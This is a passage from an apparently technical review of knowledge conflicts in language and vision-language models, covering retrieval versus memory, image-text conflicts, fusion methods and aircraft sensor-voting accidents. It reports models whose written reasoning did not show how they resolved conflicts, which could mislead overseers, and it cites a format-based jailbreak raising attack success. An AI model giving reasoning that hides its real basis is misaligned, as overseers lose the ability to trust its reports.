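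Muting also makes the model much worse at math. With the eight layers off and no document in the prompt, it solved 9.9% of the grade-school math problems in the GSM8K benchmark, compared with 64.1% for a model with ordinary fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues take the drop in this and two other tests as evidence that the method suppresses memorized knowledge, but math problems mostly require reasoning, so these layers must do more than store facts. Setting $\lambda$ back to 1 restored the score to 63.7%. A system could therefore mute the layers only when it has a document to use, though it might then struggle with questions that require both reading and arithmetic.

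Even with the layers off, 11 of a sample of 50 wrong answers came from the model's memory. These were typically dates, counts or names. For eight of those 11 questions, the model gave the same wrong answer in all five further attempts.

### Steering heads and features

Other methods act on attention heads, the parts of a layer that each copy particular information from one token to another. PH3 (Jin and colleagues, 2024) sorts influential heads into "memory heads" and "context heads" and switches off the group the designer wants to weaken.

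Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that a head's role can change with the type of conflict. They gave a small Gemma model a sentence that stated the wrong capital for a country, and identified the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the wrong capital. When a coherent paragraph made the same false claim, removing two of those heads decreased that probability instead. Removing one of them had raised it by 13 percentage points with the sentence, but lowered it by 17 with the paragraph. Fouilhé and colleagues cite this as evidence that heads can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly, although replacing a single sentence with a persuasive paragraph is a fairly big change. A designer who tunes such a method on one kind of contradiction may strengthen the wrong source on another.

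Removing many heads at once can also work less well than removing a few. When a coherent paragraph contradicted the model's memory, removing the most useful head raised the probability of the remembered answer from 3% to 12%. Removing the best three raised it to 24%, but removing the best ten raised it to only 14%. Removing an early head changes the input to later ones, so they may no longer behave as they did when the researchers tested them one at a time.

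Li and colleagues designed JuICE, short for "Just Run Twice", to avoid both problems. It selects only heads that have the desired effect under every type of conflict tested, and needs as few as four examples to find them. The model first processes the prompt unmodified while JuICE saves those heads' outputs. On a second run, JuICE adds scaled copies of the saved outputs, with a positive scale to strengthen a head's contribution or a negative one to weaken it. Because the copies come from an unmodified run, adjusting one head doesn't distort the adjustment to the next. On five datasets where the model should follow the prompt over its memory, the Gemma model's average accuracy was 45.0% unmodified, 51.1% with CAD, 60.0% with PH3 and 66.2% with JuICE.

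SpARE works on smaller units than heads. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a model's hidden state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers look for features that tend to be active when the model answers from memory and others that tend to be active when it answers from the document, then remove one set from the hidden state and add the other. A feature's role could also depend on the type of conflict, so a designer would want to test it on more than one type.

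Changing the model's internals is the only one of these approaches that could help when two memories contradict each other. *Where Knowledge Collides* tested several such interventions, including JuICE, on models trained with conflicting facts. The interventions were much less effective for real people and events than for invented people. Attention heads that specialized in one of the two competing facts were much rarer in the real cases, which may explain part of the difference. The study found no heads that resolve conflicts in general.

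### What the benchmarks count as correct

Most of the gains above are in faithfulness, or agreement with the supplied document. A faithful answer is accurate only if the document is. NQ-Swap, which consists of Longpre and colleagues' altered passages, counts the substituted name as correct. One passage says that Paige O'Hara played Captain Phasma in *Star Wars: The Force Awakens*. Llama-3.1-8B was marked wrong when it correctly named Gwendoline Christie with ordinary decoding, and marked right when it named O'Hara with CAD and FCD.

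ConFiQA also uses counterfactual documents, so ParamMute's gain of 54.63 points mostly measures how much more often the model repeated false statements from those documents.

False answers are useful in these benchmarks because a model couldn't have produced them from memory, so researchers can tell whether it is using the document. The ability to follow a document over memory is also useful when the document reports something that happened after the model's training. But the scores don't show whether a system would be more accurate with documents of mixed quality. Lee and colleagues say that a system should check passages from sources it doesn't control before using FCD, because the method makes the model follow false passages too.

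CoFaithfulQA is more realistic, since its conflicts come from real mistakes in the model's memory. But the main test includes only questions where the document is right and the memory is wrong, so weakening the memory can't turn a right answer into a wrong one. In a harder version, Huang and colleagues added two more retrieved passages and some questions the model could answer from memory, but they always included the passage with the right answer.

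It is also unclear how many models need a push toward the document. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always followed Jeripity Venkata's false sentences, so they relied very little on the memory that this method would suppress. But in Huang and colleagues' tests, an unmodified Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters gave the document's answer to only 8% of ConFiQA questions, while a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters did so for 51%. A designer would have to measure whether a particular model favors the document or its memory, using the prompts it will receive in practice.

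### When the document is wrong

Jiang and colleagues tested the case that most faithfulness benchmarks leave out. They first asked each model three versions of a question without a document, to establish what it knew. They then took 400 questions that the model could answer from memory and supplied a document with a wrong answer. These are the percentages of right answers, including those for adaptive regime routing (ARR), a method they propose:

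| Model | No document | False document | False document, CAD | False document, ARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 92 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 33.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 72 | 5.3 | 0.3 | 22.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 15.8 |

The models would have avoided most of these errors by answering from memory alone. When a document said that the capital of France was Lyon, every model answered "Lyon" with ordinary decoding, although each had answered "Paris" without the document. AdaCAD, CoCoA and CAD also produced "Lyon". Weakening the memory made the results slightly worse, but the false document caused nearly all of the errors.

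CAD also did badly in this study when the document was right and the model's memory was wrong, which is the situation it is meant for. Llama-3-8B's score fell from 59.5% to 21.8%. Part of the drop occurred because strong settings made this model copy whole sentences from the document, while the scoring required an exact match.

For each token, ARR compares the model's confidence in its top choice with and without the document. If the document makes the model more confident, ARR strengthens the document's influence. Otherwise, it moves the answer back toward memory. As in AdaCAD, the size of the adjustment depends on how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. In the two-word example, the model is 98% sure of its top choice without the document and only 62% sure with it, so ARR would lower the probability of the document's answer from 38% to 25%, whereas CAD raised it to 95%.

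The table shows that ARR recovers fewer than half of the answers that the models would have got right from memory. It can also reduce accuracy when the documents are sound, as on Natural Questions, where Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 60.4% to 48.4%.

JuICE did much better against false documents, but Li and colleagues had specified which source it should favor. When a persuasive paragraph gave a false answer, the unmodified Gemma model was right 0.2% of the time. Instructing the model to answer from memory raised this to 10.5%, PH3 raised it to 42.4%, and JuICE raised it to 73.4%. With no false paragraph in the prompt, the unmodified model scored 78.1%. So a designer who knows that a document is wrong would do better to delete it, unless it also contains information the model needs.

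ARR has no direct information about which source is right, so it chooses between them using the model's confidence, which is an unreliable guide. A model trained before the 2026 World Cup final could be 98% sure that Argentina are the reigning champions. If a correct report of Spain's victory reduced that confidence to 62%, ARR would treat the report as the weaker source and move the answer back toward Argentina.

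## Conflicts between images, sound and text

Telling a multimodal model which input to use doesn't stop the other input from affecting its answer. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, gave four models mismatched images and captions, such as a photograph of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat", then asked either what was in the image or what the caption said. Almost all the models did worse than when given that input alone, and most of their wrong answers matched the other input. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision often named the object in the image when asked about the caption. Qwen2.5-VL made the opposite mistake on two collections of tiny photographs but did well on most of the other collections.

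A user's question can also contradict an image. Zhang and colleagues divided such conflicts into object, attribute and relationship conflicts, and built MMMC, a set of 20,000 questions that contain them. A language model altered ordinary questions about photographs so that each one mentioned something the photograph didn't show, and people checked the results. A good answer points out the mistake. Every model they tested accepted the false premise more than 40% of the time, including GPT-4o at 57% and LLaVA-v1.5 at 84%. Relationship conflicts were the hardest.

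A model that accepts the question's premise has to invent something to answer it, which is close to rationalization. But suppression can't help here, because if the designer removes the question, the system has nothing to answer. Asking models to check the image first lowered LLaVA-NeXT's rate from 67% to 50% but raised the smallest model's from 41% to 60%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded answers matching the correct one lowered LLaVA-v1.5's rate from 84% to 30%. The same training reduced InstructBLIP's scores on two unrelated tests by about three-quarters.

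### Confidence and built-in preference

When an image and text conflict, which one a model follows depends largely on how certain it is about each when given only that one, and on a built-in preference for images or for text, according to Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *When Modalities Conflict*. The preference remains when the model is equally certain about both.

They tested this with pictures of colored shapes and texts that gave a different color, and varied the difficulty of each separately. They could make a red square small and partly cover it, or replace "The square is blue" with a statement that the square shares its color with a morpho butterfly's wings. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is near zero when the model puts almost all of its probability on one word and grows as the probability spreads out. If $H_t$ is the entropy with the text alone and $H_v$ the entropy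 with the image alone, the relative uncertainty is

$$\Delta H = \frac{2(H_t - H_v)}{H_t + H_v}$$

A negative value means that the model is more certain about the text. In all six models, the chance of following the text fell steadily as this value rose. The balance point is the value at which a model is equally likely to follow either input. It was near or above zero for the LLaVA models, which were neutral or leaned toward text, and below zero for the Qwen models, which leaned toward images. Suppose the entropy is 0.2 for the text and 0.6 for the image, so $\Delta H$ is −1. A model with a balance point of −1 would be equally likely to follow either, even though its entropy is three times as high for the image.

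Qwen2-VL followed the image more often than Qwen2.5-VL did. Separating the two factors shows that this was mainly because more of these images were easy for Qwen2-VL, and that Qwen2.5-VL had the stronger built-in preference for images.

Following the more certain input resembles a precision-weighted average, and it would be sensible if certainty reflected reliability. In these tests, though, certainty mostly reflects how easy an input is to interpret. A false caption in plain words is easy to interpret, and a photograph taken in bad light is hard. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Modality Preference*, tested the effect by blurring images for the model Qwen3-VL. These are the percentages of its answers that matched the image:

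| | Original | Slight blur | Moderate blur | Heavy blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image alone | 85.4 | 84.1 | 77.4 | 65.1 |
| Image and contradictory text | 47.3 | 40.0 | 14.1 | 3.2 |

When the images were heavily blurred, the model could still answer about two-thirds of the questions from the image, but it almost never did so when a text contradicted the image. A small loss of quality in one input can therefore be enough to make the model rely almost entirely on the other.

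### The effect of order and format

Images and texts usually differ in both content and form, so it is hard to tell which difference a model is responding to. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (Lee, Yoon and Kim, 2026) removed the difference in content by using pictures of written passages. It tested 13 models on two collections of false or altered passages, ConflictQA and NQ-Swap.

The first experiment used a single passage that contradicted the model's parametric memory, supplied either as ordinary text or as a picture. On ConflictQA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently gave the passage's answer 2.5 times as often when the passage was a picture as when it was text. GPT-4o was also more likely to follow pictures on ConflictQA, but it was more likely to follow text on NQ-Swap.

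They then supplied a text and a picture that supported different wrong answers. In the scores below, 100 means that whenever a model followed one of the two, it was always the picture, and −100 means that it was always the text:

| Model | ConflictQA, picture first | ConflictQA, text first | NQ-Swap, picture first | NQ-Swap, text first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 85 | 4 | 19 |
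| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 63 | 4 | 7 |
| InternVL3-8B | −93 | 59 | −47 | 22 |
| OmniVinci | −65 | 87 | 1 | −1 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −82 | −86 | −31 | −43 |

Reversing the order changed the preferred form for eight of the 13 models on ConflictQA and six on NQ-Swap. Seven of the eight preferred whichever form came second, much as text models often favor the last thing in the prompt. Preferences also varied by dataset. OmniVinci had strong preferences on ConflictQA and almost none on NQ-Swap, perhaps because NQ-Swap's passages differ only in the name of the answer.

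These results may not carry over to photographs, because a picture of a paragraph tests reading more than seeing. They do matter for systems that handle scanned documents and screenshots. If a designer keeps both inputs and relies on the model to prefer one format, changing the order of the inputs could reverse that preference. Format can also affect safety, since presenting harmful requests as pictures raised the attack success rate by about 7 percentage points on average.

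### Why models rarely report these conflicts

Models are much worse at reporting a conflict between an image and a text than a conflict between two texts or two images. In *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning*, Wu, Kale and Raghunathan (2025) started with 500 questions about photographs. For each question, they made a description that matched the photograph, a description that contradicted it, and an image based on the contradictory description. They could then present the same disagreement as two texts, two images, or one of each. Models pointed out as many as 90% of the conflicts within one modality but as few as 3% of those between modalities.

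The models noticed conflicts between two images about as often as conflicts between two texts, so trouble perceiving images doesn't explain this. Similarly, models often noticed conflicts between two English news stories or two Chinese ones, but far fewer between an English story and a Chinese one. The standard prompt didn't ask the models to look for conflicts, and adding an instruction to report them raised detection but didn't close the gap.

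Wu and colleagues trace the problem to how the model divides its attention. It gives every token a raw score and then converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%. Suppose that text tends to get a raw score of 5 and images tend to get 3:

| Inputs | Raw scores | Shares of attention |
|---|---|---|
| Two texts | 5 and 5 | 50% and 50% |
| Two images | 3 and 3 | 50% and 50% |
| A text and an image | 5 and 3 | 88% and 12% |

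The lower score is a problem only when an image competes with a text, because two images are both scored low and only the difference between scores matters. This would also explain why training a model on more images doesn't help, since it can do well on images alone without correcting the difference between image and text scores. Wu and colleagues had more success when they combined several modalities in the same training example.

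To test this explanation, they artificially increased the attention to the neglected input. Detection improved by up to 43 percentage points for conflicts between languages and by 18 for conflicts between text and images. The imbalance is therefore at least part of the cause, though the smaller gain for images leaves much of the gap unexplained.

As with conflicting texts, the models may contain more information about the conflict than their answers show. Hua and colleagues trained probes on the final layers, and these detected almost perfectly whether an image and its caption agreed. The images mostly showed one main object, so a mismatch may be harder to detect in a crowded scene. Hua and colleagues also grouped the hidden states by similarity and checked whether the groups matched the images or the captions more closely. A model tended to answer from whichever input the groups matched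 better, and the correlation between that match and the model's accuracy was 0.94.

If a designer leaves both conflicting inputs in, the model will often follow one and not mention the other. This is much like suppression, except that nobody has chosen the rule for which input to drop.

### False captions

Models sometimes try to reconcile an image with a false caption, and the results support the worry about rationalization. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, added misleading captions to questions about counting, objects and positions. They tested five open models, all trained with reinforcement learning to reason about images, and four closed ones from OpenAI and Google.

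Accuracy fell in both groups, but much less in the closed models, which often detected that the caption didn't match the image. Many of their errors came from attempts to reconcile the two. One model reinterpreted a cooler in the image as a "bucket" to match the caption. Outputs from the two Gemini models sometimes stated the conflict explicitly, but followed the image in some cases and the caption in others.

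Like the second Tsutomu Seki, the bucket appears only because it makes two sources compatible. Zhao and colleagues give it as an illustration and don't count how often such reinterpretations happened. They also found that adding a short disclaimer to the caption, such as "but I could be wrong", recovered much of the lost accuracy, so a designer can reduce the damage without removing the caption. Letting the open models answer "I'm not sure" generally didn't help, so they weren't just guessing because they had to choose something.

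Training on both true and false captions also made a model more resistant to false ones. Zhao and colleagues included true captions because a model trained only on false ones could learn to ignore every caption. Any designer who trains a system to ignore a source takes the same risk if the source is wrong in every training example.

### False statements in the model's own reasoning

A false statement can also come from the model itself, if it misreads an image and then builds on the mistake. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (Lyu, Shi and Wang, 2026) simulated this by inserting one false sentence at the start of a model's reasoning. In one example, Kimi-VL correctly identified a cap in a photograph as black. When its reasoning began with a statement that the cap was red, it answered "red", although it still had access to the photograph.

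They tested ten open models on 3,000 questions about photographs, charts and math problems, and counted only the questions that a model had answered correctly without the false sentence. They also replaced each image with a written version of the same evidence. The models still reached the right answer in these percentages of cases:

| Evidence | Photographs | Charts | Math problems |
|---|---|---|---|
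| Image | 50 | 69 | 78 |
| Text | 86 | 79 | 87 |

A neutral sentence in the same place left accuracy on photographs at 94%, so the insertion itself did little harm. Uncertainty about the images wasn't the main problem either, since a model recovered only 47.5% of the time even on photographs where it had been more than 99% sure of the right answer. Written evidence probably helped because it was text, like the false sentence, which fits the finding that models detect conflicts within one modality more easily.

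The models that went wrong still attended to the right part of the image but almost never questioned the false sentence. Strengthening their attention to the image changed the recovery rate by at most about 5 percentage points. Extra attention had worked better for Wu and colleagues, but their models had to report a conflict between two inputs rather than overrule a statement in their own reasoning.

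The source of the false statement had a large effect, but its direction depended on the model. On photographs, moving the statement from the model's reasoning to the user's prompt raised Kimi-VL's recovery from 17% to 64% but lowered Gemma 4's from 84% to 37%. A model that resists false captions therefore won't necessarily correct its own mistakes.

Adding "Let me check this condition against the image" after the false sentence improved all ten models' results on photographs by 2 to 15 points. However, it also led some models to change correct answers when the inserted sentence was true. On charts, Qwen3.6-35B did this with about a fifth of its correct answers. Training on examples of successful checking worked better, raising InternVL3.5-8B's overall recovery from 61% to 88%, compared with 70% after training on the same questions with true sentences.

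The model's written reasoning can also fail to show how it handled the conflict. Lyu and colleagues found that more than half of the recoveries were silent, meaning the model used the correct fact without mentioning the false one. In a similar test, Zhao and colleagues found models that chose the right answer while their reasoning still supported the wrong one. The models whose accuracy held up best had the most such mismatches. An overseer who read only the reasoning would think such a model had been misled.

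### How often the text has to be wrong

Whether to remove the text depends largely on how often it is wrong. Pan and colleagues oppose simply removing a modality, because it discards useful information whenever the inputs agree. Their own figures make it possible to estimate when this cost is worth paying. These are the percentages of correct answers, with the image taken as always right:

| Model | Image alone | With agreeing text | With contradictory text |
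|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 85.4 | 94.5 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 84.4 | 94.5 | 32.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 86.8 | 95.9 | 33.5 |
| InternVL3 | 82.5 | 94.0 | 30.1 |

If a share $f$ of the texts contradict the image, keeping the text gives Qwen3-VL an accuracy of about $94.5 - 47.3f$ percent. This is higher than the 85.4% from the image alone when $f$ is below 19%. For the other three models, the threshold is between about 15% and 18%.

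If these thresholds carried over to medicine, they would justify keeping radiologists' reports, since only 3–5% contain errors or discrepancies, and dropping captions from a website where a quarter are wrong. The calculation would change if the image could also be wrong, or if the text contained information missing from the image.

A system that could recognize contradictory texts would do better than either fixed rule. With Qwen3-VL, it could use both inputs when they agreed, for 94.5% accuracy, and the image alone when they didn't, for 85.4%.

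### A system that fuses or drops

*To Fuse or to Drop?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recognizes emotions from a speaker's words, voice and face, and decides for each input whether to combine conflicting sources or drop one. The paper divides conflicts into mild ones, where combining the sources helps, and severe ones, where it does harm. Friendly words in a hostile voice are a severe conflict, while a neutral sentence in a cheerful voice is a mild one, because the voice conveys an emotion that the words leave open.

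Ideally, a conflict would count as severe if even a perfect system with all the inputs got the answer wrong. No such system exists, so Yu and colleagues use a simpler rule. In CH-SIMS, a collection of Chinese video clips, people rated the words, voice and face separately and then rated the whole clip. A conflict is severe if any separate rating is positive when the overall rating is negative, or the reverse. All other cases count as mild. In the test set, 149 clips counted as severe and 308 as mild.

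Three existing fusion models averaged 60% accuracy on the mild clips and 42% on the severe ones. Yu and colleagues conclude that indiscriminate fusion may make errors worse when inputs contradict each other. But the severe clips may simply be harder, and they don't report how well a model did on the same clips from the words, voice or face alone. The people who rated the clips settled on an overall rating with all the inputs available, so these conflicts could be reconciled.

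The system works as follows:

1. Separate networks process the words, the voice and the face.
2. During training, the text network learns to match the emotional predictions of the other two. The training gives more weight to the moments when the voice or face most clearly indicates the right emotion. This step is meant to deal with mild conflicts.
3. The system produces four candidate predictions, one from all three inputs together and one each from the words, the voice and the face.
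4. Another network receives information from all three inputs and chooses one of the four predictions. This step is meant to deal with severe conflicts.

The choosing network learns by trial and error. If $p$ is the probability that the chosen prediction gave to its top answer, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} +p & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -p & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

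A right answer with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.9 to the score, while a wrong answer subtracts 0.9 at that probability and only 0.4 at a probability of 0.4. The network therefore learns to avoid predictions that are likely to be confidently wrong. Training requires labels for the correct emotion, but not for which input was reliable.

### How much dropping helped

The main test used MELD, a collection of lines from the television series *Friends* with an emotion label for each line. The score is a weighted F1, which balances missed emotions against false alarms and gives common emotions more weight:

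| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Face alone | 40.33 |
| Voice alone | 53.64 |
| Words alone | 67.00 |
| Simple fusion, which joins the three sets of features | 64.45 |
| Fusion with attention between the inputs | 67.26 |
| Fusion with the training in step 2 | 68.12 |
| Full system | 68.84 |

Adding voice and face to the words through simple fusion gave worse results than using the words alone, which is good evidence that more inputs can hurt. But the full system scored only 1.84 points higher than the words alone, and the option to drop inputs accounts for just 0.72 of those points. By accuracy, the full system got about 29 more of the 2,610 test lines right than the words-only system. DialogueMMT, a method built on a large language model, scored 70.66.

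The gains look bigger on the clips with conflicts. The full system was right on 50.3% of the severe ones, compared with 44.1% for the best of the three existing models. The gain was even larger on the mild ones, at 72.4% compared with 61.8%. If dropping inputs were the main reason for the improvement, the gain should have been larger on the severe clips. Yu and colleagues didn't test their system on these clips without the choosing step, so it's unclear how much that step contributed.

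The choosing network also used suppression less than the framework's description might suggest. It chose the fused prediction for 62% of mild conflicts and still did so for 49% of severe ones. It used the words alone for 25% of severe conflicts and the voice alone for 20%. Adding three options that each dropped only one input slightly worsened the results, perhaps because the network then had more to learn from the same limited data.

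### Sarcasm

Sarcasm is the clearest case in which the conflict itself is evidence. In one clip, someone says, "Zhang Yang, thank you." The words are positive, but the voice and face are not. The system disregarded the text prediction and correctly rated the clip as negative, at −0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Dropping the words works here because the task is only to decide how positive or negative the speaker feels. But a system has to compare the speaker's grateful words with his annoyed voice and face to detect the sarcasm, so a design that removes either one can't reliably tell whether he meant what he said.

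The correct interpretation, that the speaker used polite words to express annoyance, is also a reconciliation, because it explains everything in the clip. A model that turns a cooler into a bucket produces the same kind of explanation, but a bad one. Training or prompting a model never to look for an explanation that fits both inputs would prevent the cooler error, but the model might then miss the speaker's annoyance.

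The choosing network can make some use of the contradiction because it receives information from all three inputs before it chooses. Polite words in a hostile voice may be the pattern that leads it to choose the voice, and a filter that deleted the words at the start would remove that clue. But the final output is only an emotion or a rating, and it doesn't show that the words and the voice disagreed. Yu and colleagues mention sarcasm only as an example and don't report separate accuracy figures for it.

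### Giving an unreliable input less weight

Soft gating is a less drastic alternative to dropping an input. The system estimates the quality of each input and multiplies its features by a weight between 0 and 1, so a noisy recording still contributes something. For example, a car could give its cameras less weight at night.

*Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem with gating called dual suppression. Networks tend to rely most on whichever input is easiest to learn from. When the inputs are audio and video, that is often the audio, so the video already has less influence. If the video is also noisy, the gate reduces its influence again.

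Suppose a network already relies on sound three times as much as on video, and the gate weights sound at 0.7 and video at 0.3. The gate is meant to favor sound by 7 to 3, but the actual ratio is $0.7 \times 3$ to $0.3 \times 1$, or 7 to 1. In a test on emotional speech with noise added to the video, an adjustable gate could do worse than fixed weights that ignored quality.

Their correction divides each weight by the network's existing reliance on that input. If $\rho$ is the estimated uncertainty of an input and $\alpha$ the network's reliance on it, the new weights $w$ satisfy

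$$\frac{w_1}{w_2} = \frac{\rho_2\, \alpha_2}{\rho_1\, \alpha_1}$$

In the example, this brings the ratio back to 7 to 3. The system measures reliance by removing one input at a time and calculating how much the output changes. The correction makes sense if the network relies on sound only because sound is easier to learn from, but it could do harm if sound is more informative, just as words are far more informative than faces in MELD.

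Wei and colleagues also found that common estimates of quality missed low levels of noise and left too much weight on badly damaged inputs. They therefore train their estimator on inputs with known amounts of added noise. This should help with a blurry video or a crackling microphone, but not with a sharp photograph of the wrong patient, which contains no noise to detect.

### Credibility scores

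Tenali, Sidheekh and colleagues (2026), in *Context-specific Credibility-aware Multimodal Fusion with Conditional Probabilistic Circuits*, also remove one input at a time, but they use the result as a measure of how credible the input is. Their system first summarizes the circumstances, such as signs of damage to one of the inputs, and uses that summary to adjust how it combines the predictions. The credibility of input $i$ is then

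$$C_i = D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x, z)\ \|\ P(Y \mid x_{\setminus i}, z)\big)$$

Here $Y$ is the answer, $x$ is all the inputs, $x_{\setminus i}$ is all the inputs except input $i$, and $z$ is the summary. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the probabilities change, and is zero if they stay the same.

Suppose a system with a camera and a microphone gives "dog" a probability of 0.9. The probability would be 0.6 without the microphone and 0.88 without the camera. The divergence is 0.226 for the microphone and 0.002 for the camera, so the microphone gets 99% of the total credibility. An overseer could see from these figures that the answer depended almost entirely on sound.

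But the scores measure influence, and an input can be influential and wrong. If the microphone had picked up a recording of a dog, the audio would get the same score. Wei and colleagues use much the same measurement for nearly the opposite purpose. They treat a large change as a sign that the network may depend too much on an input. The measurement can't show which interpretation is right in a particular case, because that depends on whether the system has already learned when each input is reliable.

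In tests with heavy noise, Tenali and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 29% over methods that give each source a fixed reliability. They chose which input to damage according to the correct answer, so only certain categories might have bad sound, for example. This creates the kind of conflict they wanted to study, but the pattern of damage could also help a system guess the category, and ordinary faults would seldom provide such a clue.

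### Steering between image and text

A designer who already knows which input to trust can also adjust the model's attention heads, as the methods for weakening a text model's memory do. Hua and colleagues found "router heads" in Qwen2.5-VL that favor whichever input the question asks about, as well as heads that favor the image or the caption regardless of the question. Multiplying one router head's output by ten improved the model's answers about both images and captions on nearly all of their datasets.

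Pan and colleagues look for attention heads that influence whether the model's answer follows the image or the text. They run the model with the image alone, with the text alone, and with both. They copy one head's output from the image-only run into the run with both inputs and check whether the answer shifts toward the image. They repeat this with the text-only run and select the heads that shift the answer in both directions. Ten examples can be enough to find these heads. When the model is in use, the method raises their attention scores for the trusted input and lowers them for the other one.

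Because both inputs stay available, the system can steer the model more strongly when they conflict than when they agree. It detects conflicts by comparing the model's predictions from the image alone with those from the text alone. This comparison can't determine which input is right. In a hospital, a doctor might specify that the image takes priority over the patient's other records, but for photographs and captions from the web, either could be false.

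## Aircraft and cars that discarded a sensor

A rule for choosing between sources can work for years before it picks the wrong one. In aviation accidents, investigators can study such failures in unusual detail because flight recorders can preserve readings that the control software ignored.

The aircraft cases all involve the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Airliners measure it with small vanes on the fuselage that swing to line up with the airflow.

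### Two frozen sensors and a working one

The Airbus A321 has three of these sensors. According to the BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), from Germany's air accident investigation agency, its flight control computers used them as follows:

1. They averaged the three readings.
2. If one reading differed from the average by more than a set threshold, they rejected the unit that supplied it.
3. As long as they had rejected neither sensor 1 nor sensor 2, they calculated the angle of attack from those two alone.

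Sensor 3 was therefore mainly a check on the other two. If sensor 1 sticks by itself, it soon becomes the odd one out and the computers reject it. But suppose that sensors 1 and 2 both stick at an angle $a$ while sensor 3 correctly reads $x$. The average is $(2a+x)/3$, so the distances from it are

$$\text{working sensor: } \tfrac{2}{3}|x-a| \qquad \text{stuck sensors: } \tfrac{1}{3}|x-a|$$

The working sensor is always twice as far from the average as the stuck ones, so it reaches the threshold first. Voting usually has this weakness when sources share a fault.

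Two sensors were stuck at once on XL Airways flight 888T, an Airbus A320 that crashed off the south of France on November 27, 2008. The crew were checking the aircraft's systems before returning it to its owner. The French investigators' summary, BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, reports that sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving in level flight and that all seven people on board died.

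The pilot James Albright reproduces the investigators' findings in a case study. Three days before the flight, someone had rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering the sensors. Water got into sensors 1 and 2 and froze at cruising altitude, fixing them at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. These were normal angles for cruise, so the two readings were about right when the sensors froze, and they agreed with each other. The aircraft gave the crew no warning that the sensors were stuck.

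The crew then tested the software that is supposed to prevent a stall, planning to slow down until it activated. They did this at about 4,000 feet, although the Airbus manual specified 14,000. Because the two sensors were stuck at a cruise angle, the protection never activated, and the cockpit display showed minimum speeds that were too low. The crew waited while the aircraft slowed to a stall. A separate stall warning sounded at 99 knots, close to the angle at which it should sound, which indicates that sensor 3 was still working. By then the automatic trim had moved the tail's stabilizer fully nose-up, and the crew lost control when they applied full thrust. The recordings end 62 seconds after the first warning.

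If this A320 followed the same rule as the A321, sensor 3 did not affect the stall protection, whether or not the computers rejected it.

One check did catch the fault. The aircraft estimated its weight in two ways, from the angle of attack and from its takeoff weight minus the fuel it had burned. The estimates disagreed, and a display showed the message "CHECK GW", for gross weight, which referred to the aircraft's weight and not to the sensors. Nobody in the cockpit noticed it. The estimate based on fuel exposed the fault because it didn't rely on the two identical sensors, whose agreement had hidden it.

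### A warning about the wrong sensor

On Lufthansa flight 1829, an A321 that left Bilbao on November 5, 2014 with 109 people on board, frozen sensors had the opposite effect and activated the stall protection when it wasn't needed. Sensors 1 and 2 froze about eight minutes after takeoff, giving a combined reading of about 4.5 degrees. This did no harm at first, because the protection activates only above a certain angle. But that limit falls as the aircraft's speed rises relative to the speed of sound, and it was down to 4.2 degrees by the time the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot. Because the stuck reading was now above the limit, the software pushed the nose down.

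The co-pilot pulled back on the stick, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. The captain took over and leveled off about 4,000 feet below where the dive had begun, but he had to keep pulling back on the stick to stay level.

The aircraft dived because a fixed rule gave sensors 1 and 2 priority over sensor 3. The computers had accepted sensor 3's reading as valid but did not use it, so the frozen readings from the other two lowered the nose. The vote could not have caused the dive, because it rejected sensor 3, the only correct one, about a minute after the dive began.

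The rejection also made the aircraft's fault display misleading, because it listed sensor 3 when the crew looked for a cause. Technicians on the ground suggested checking the three readings and, if necessary, switching off the unit connected to sensor 3. The crew switched it off, found that nothing changed, and switched it back on. Sixteen minutes later, the technicians wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. They inferred this from the readings, which the aircraft had sent them automatically about seven minutes after the dive began. The crew then switched off the unit for sensor 2. With sensor 3 already rejected, this forced the flight controls into a mode without the stall protection, and the captain could stop pulling, 55 minutes after the dive began.

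A message that names one source as faulty can therefore be worse than one that reports only a disagreement, because it presents the system's guess as a finding. The technicians had all three numbers, so they could correct the guess.

Reports of several blocked probes on one aircraft led regulators to change the monitoring. *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2019), an order from the US Federal Aviation Administration, required new flight control software on about 1,250 US aircraft to better detect blocked sensors. A frozen sensor can be recognized over time, even if the other sensors are wrong, because its reading stays the same while the aircraft changes speed and attitude.

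### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that automatically pushes the nose down when the angle of attack is too high. According to Albright's website, Code7700, two flight control computers took turns controlling the aircraft's pitch. Each could obtain the other's data but wasn't allowed to use it, so MCAS acted on the sensor on the active computer's side, regardless of which sensor was more reliable.

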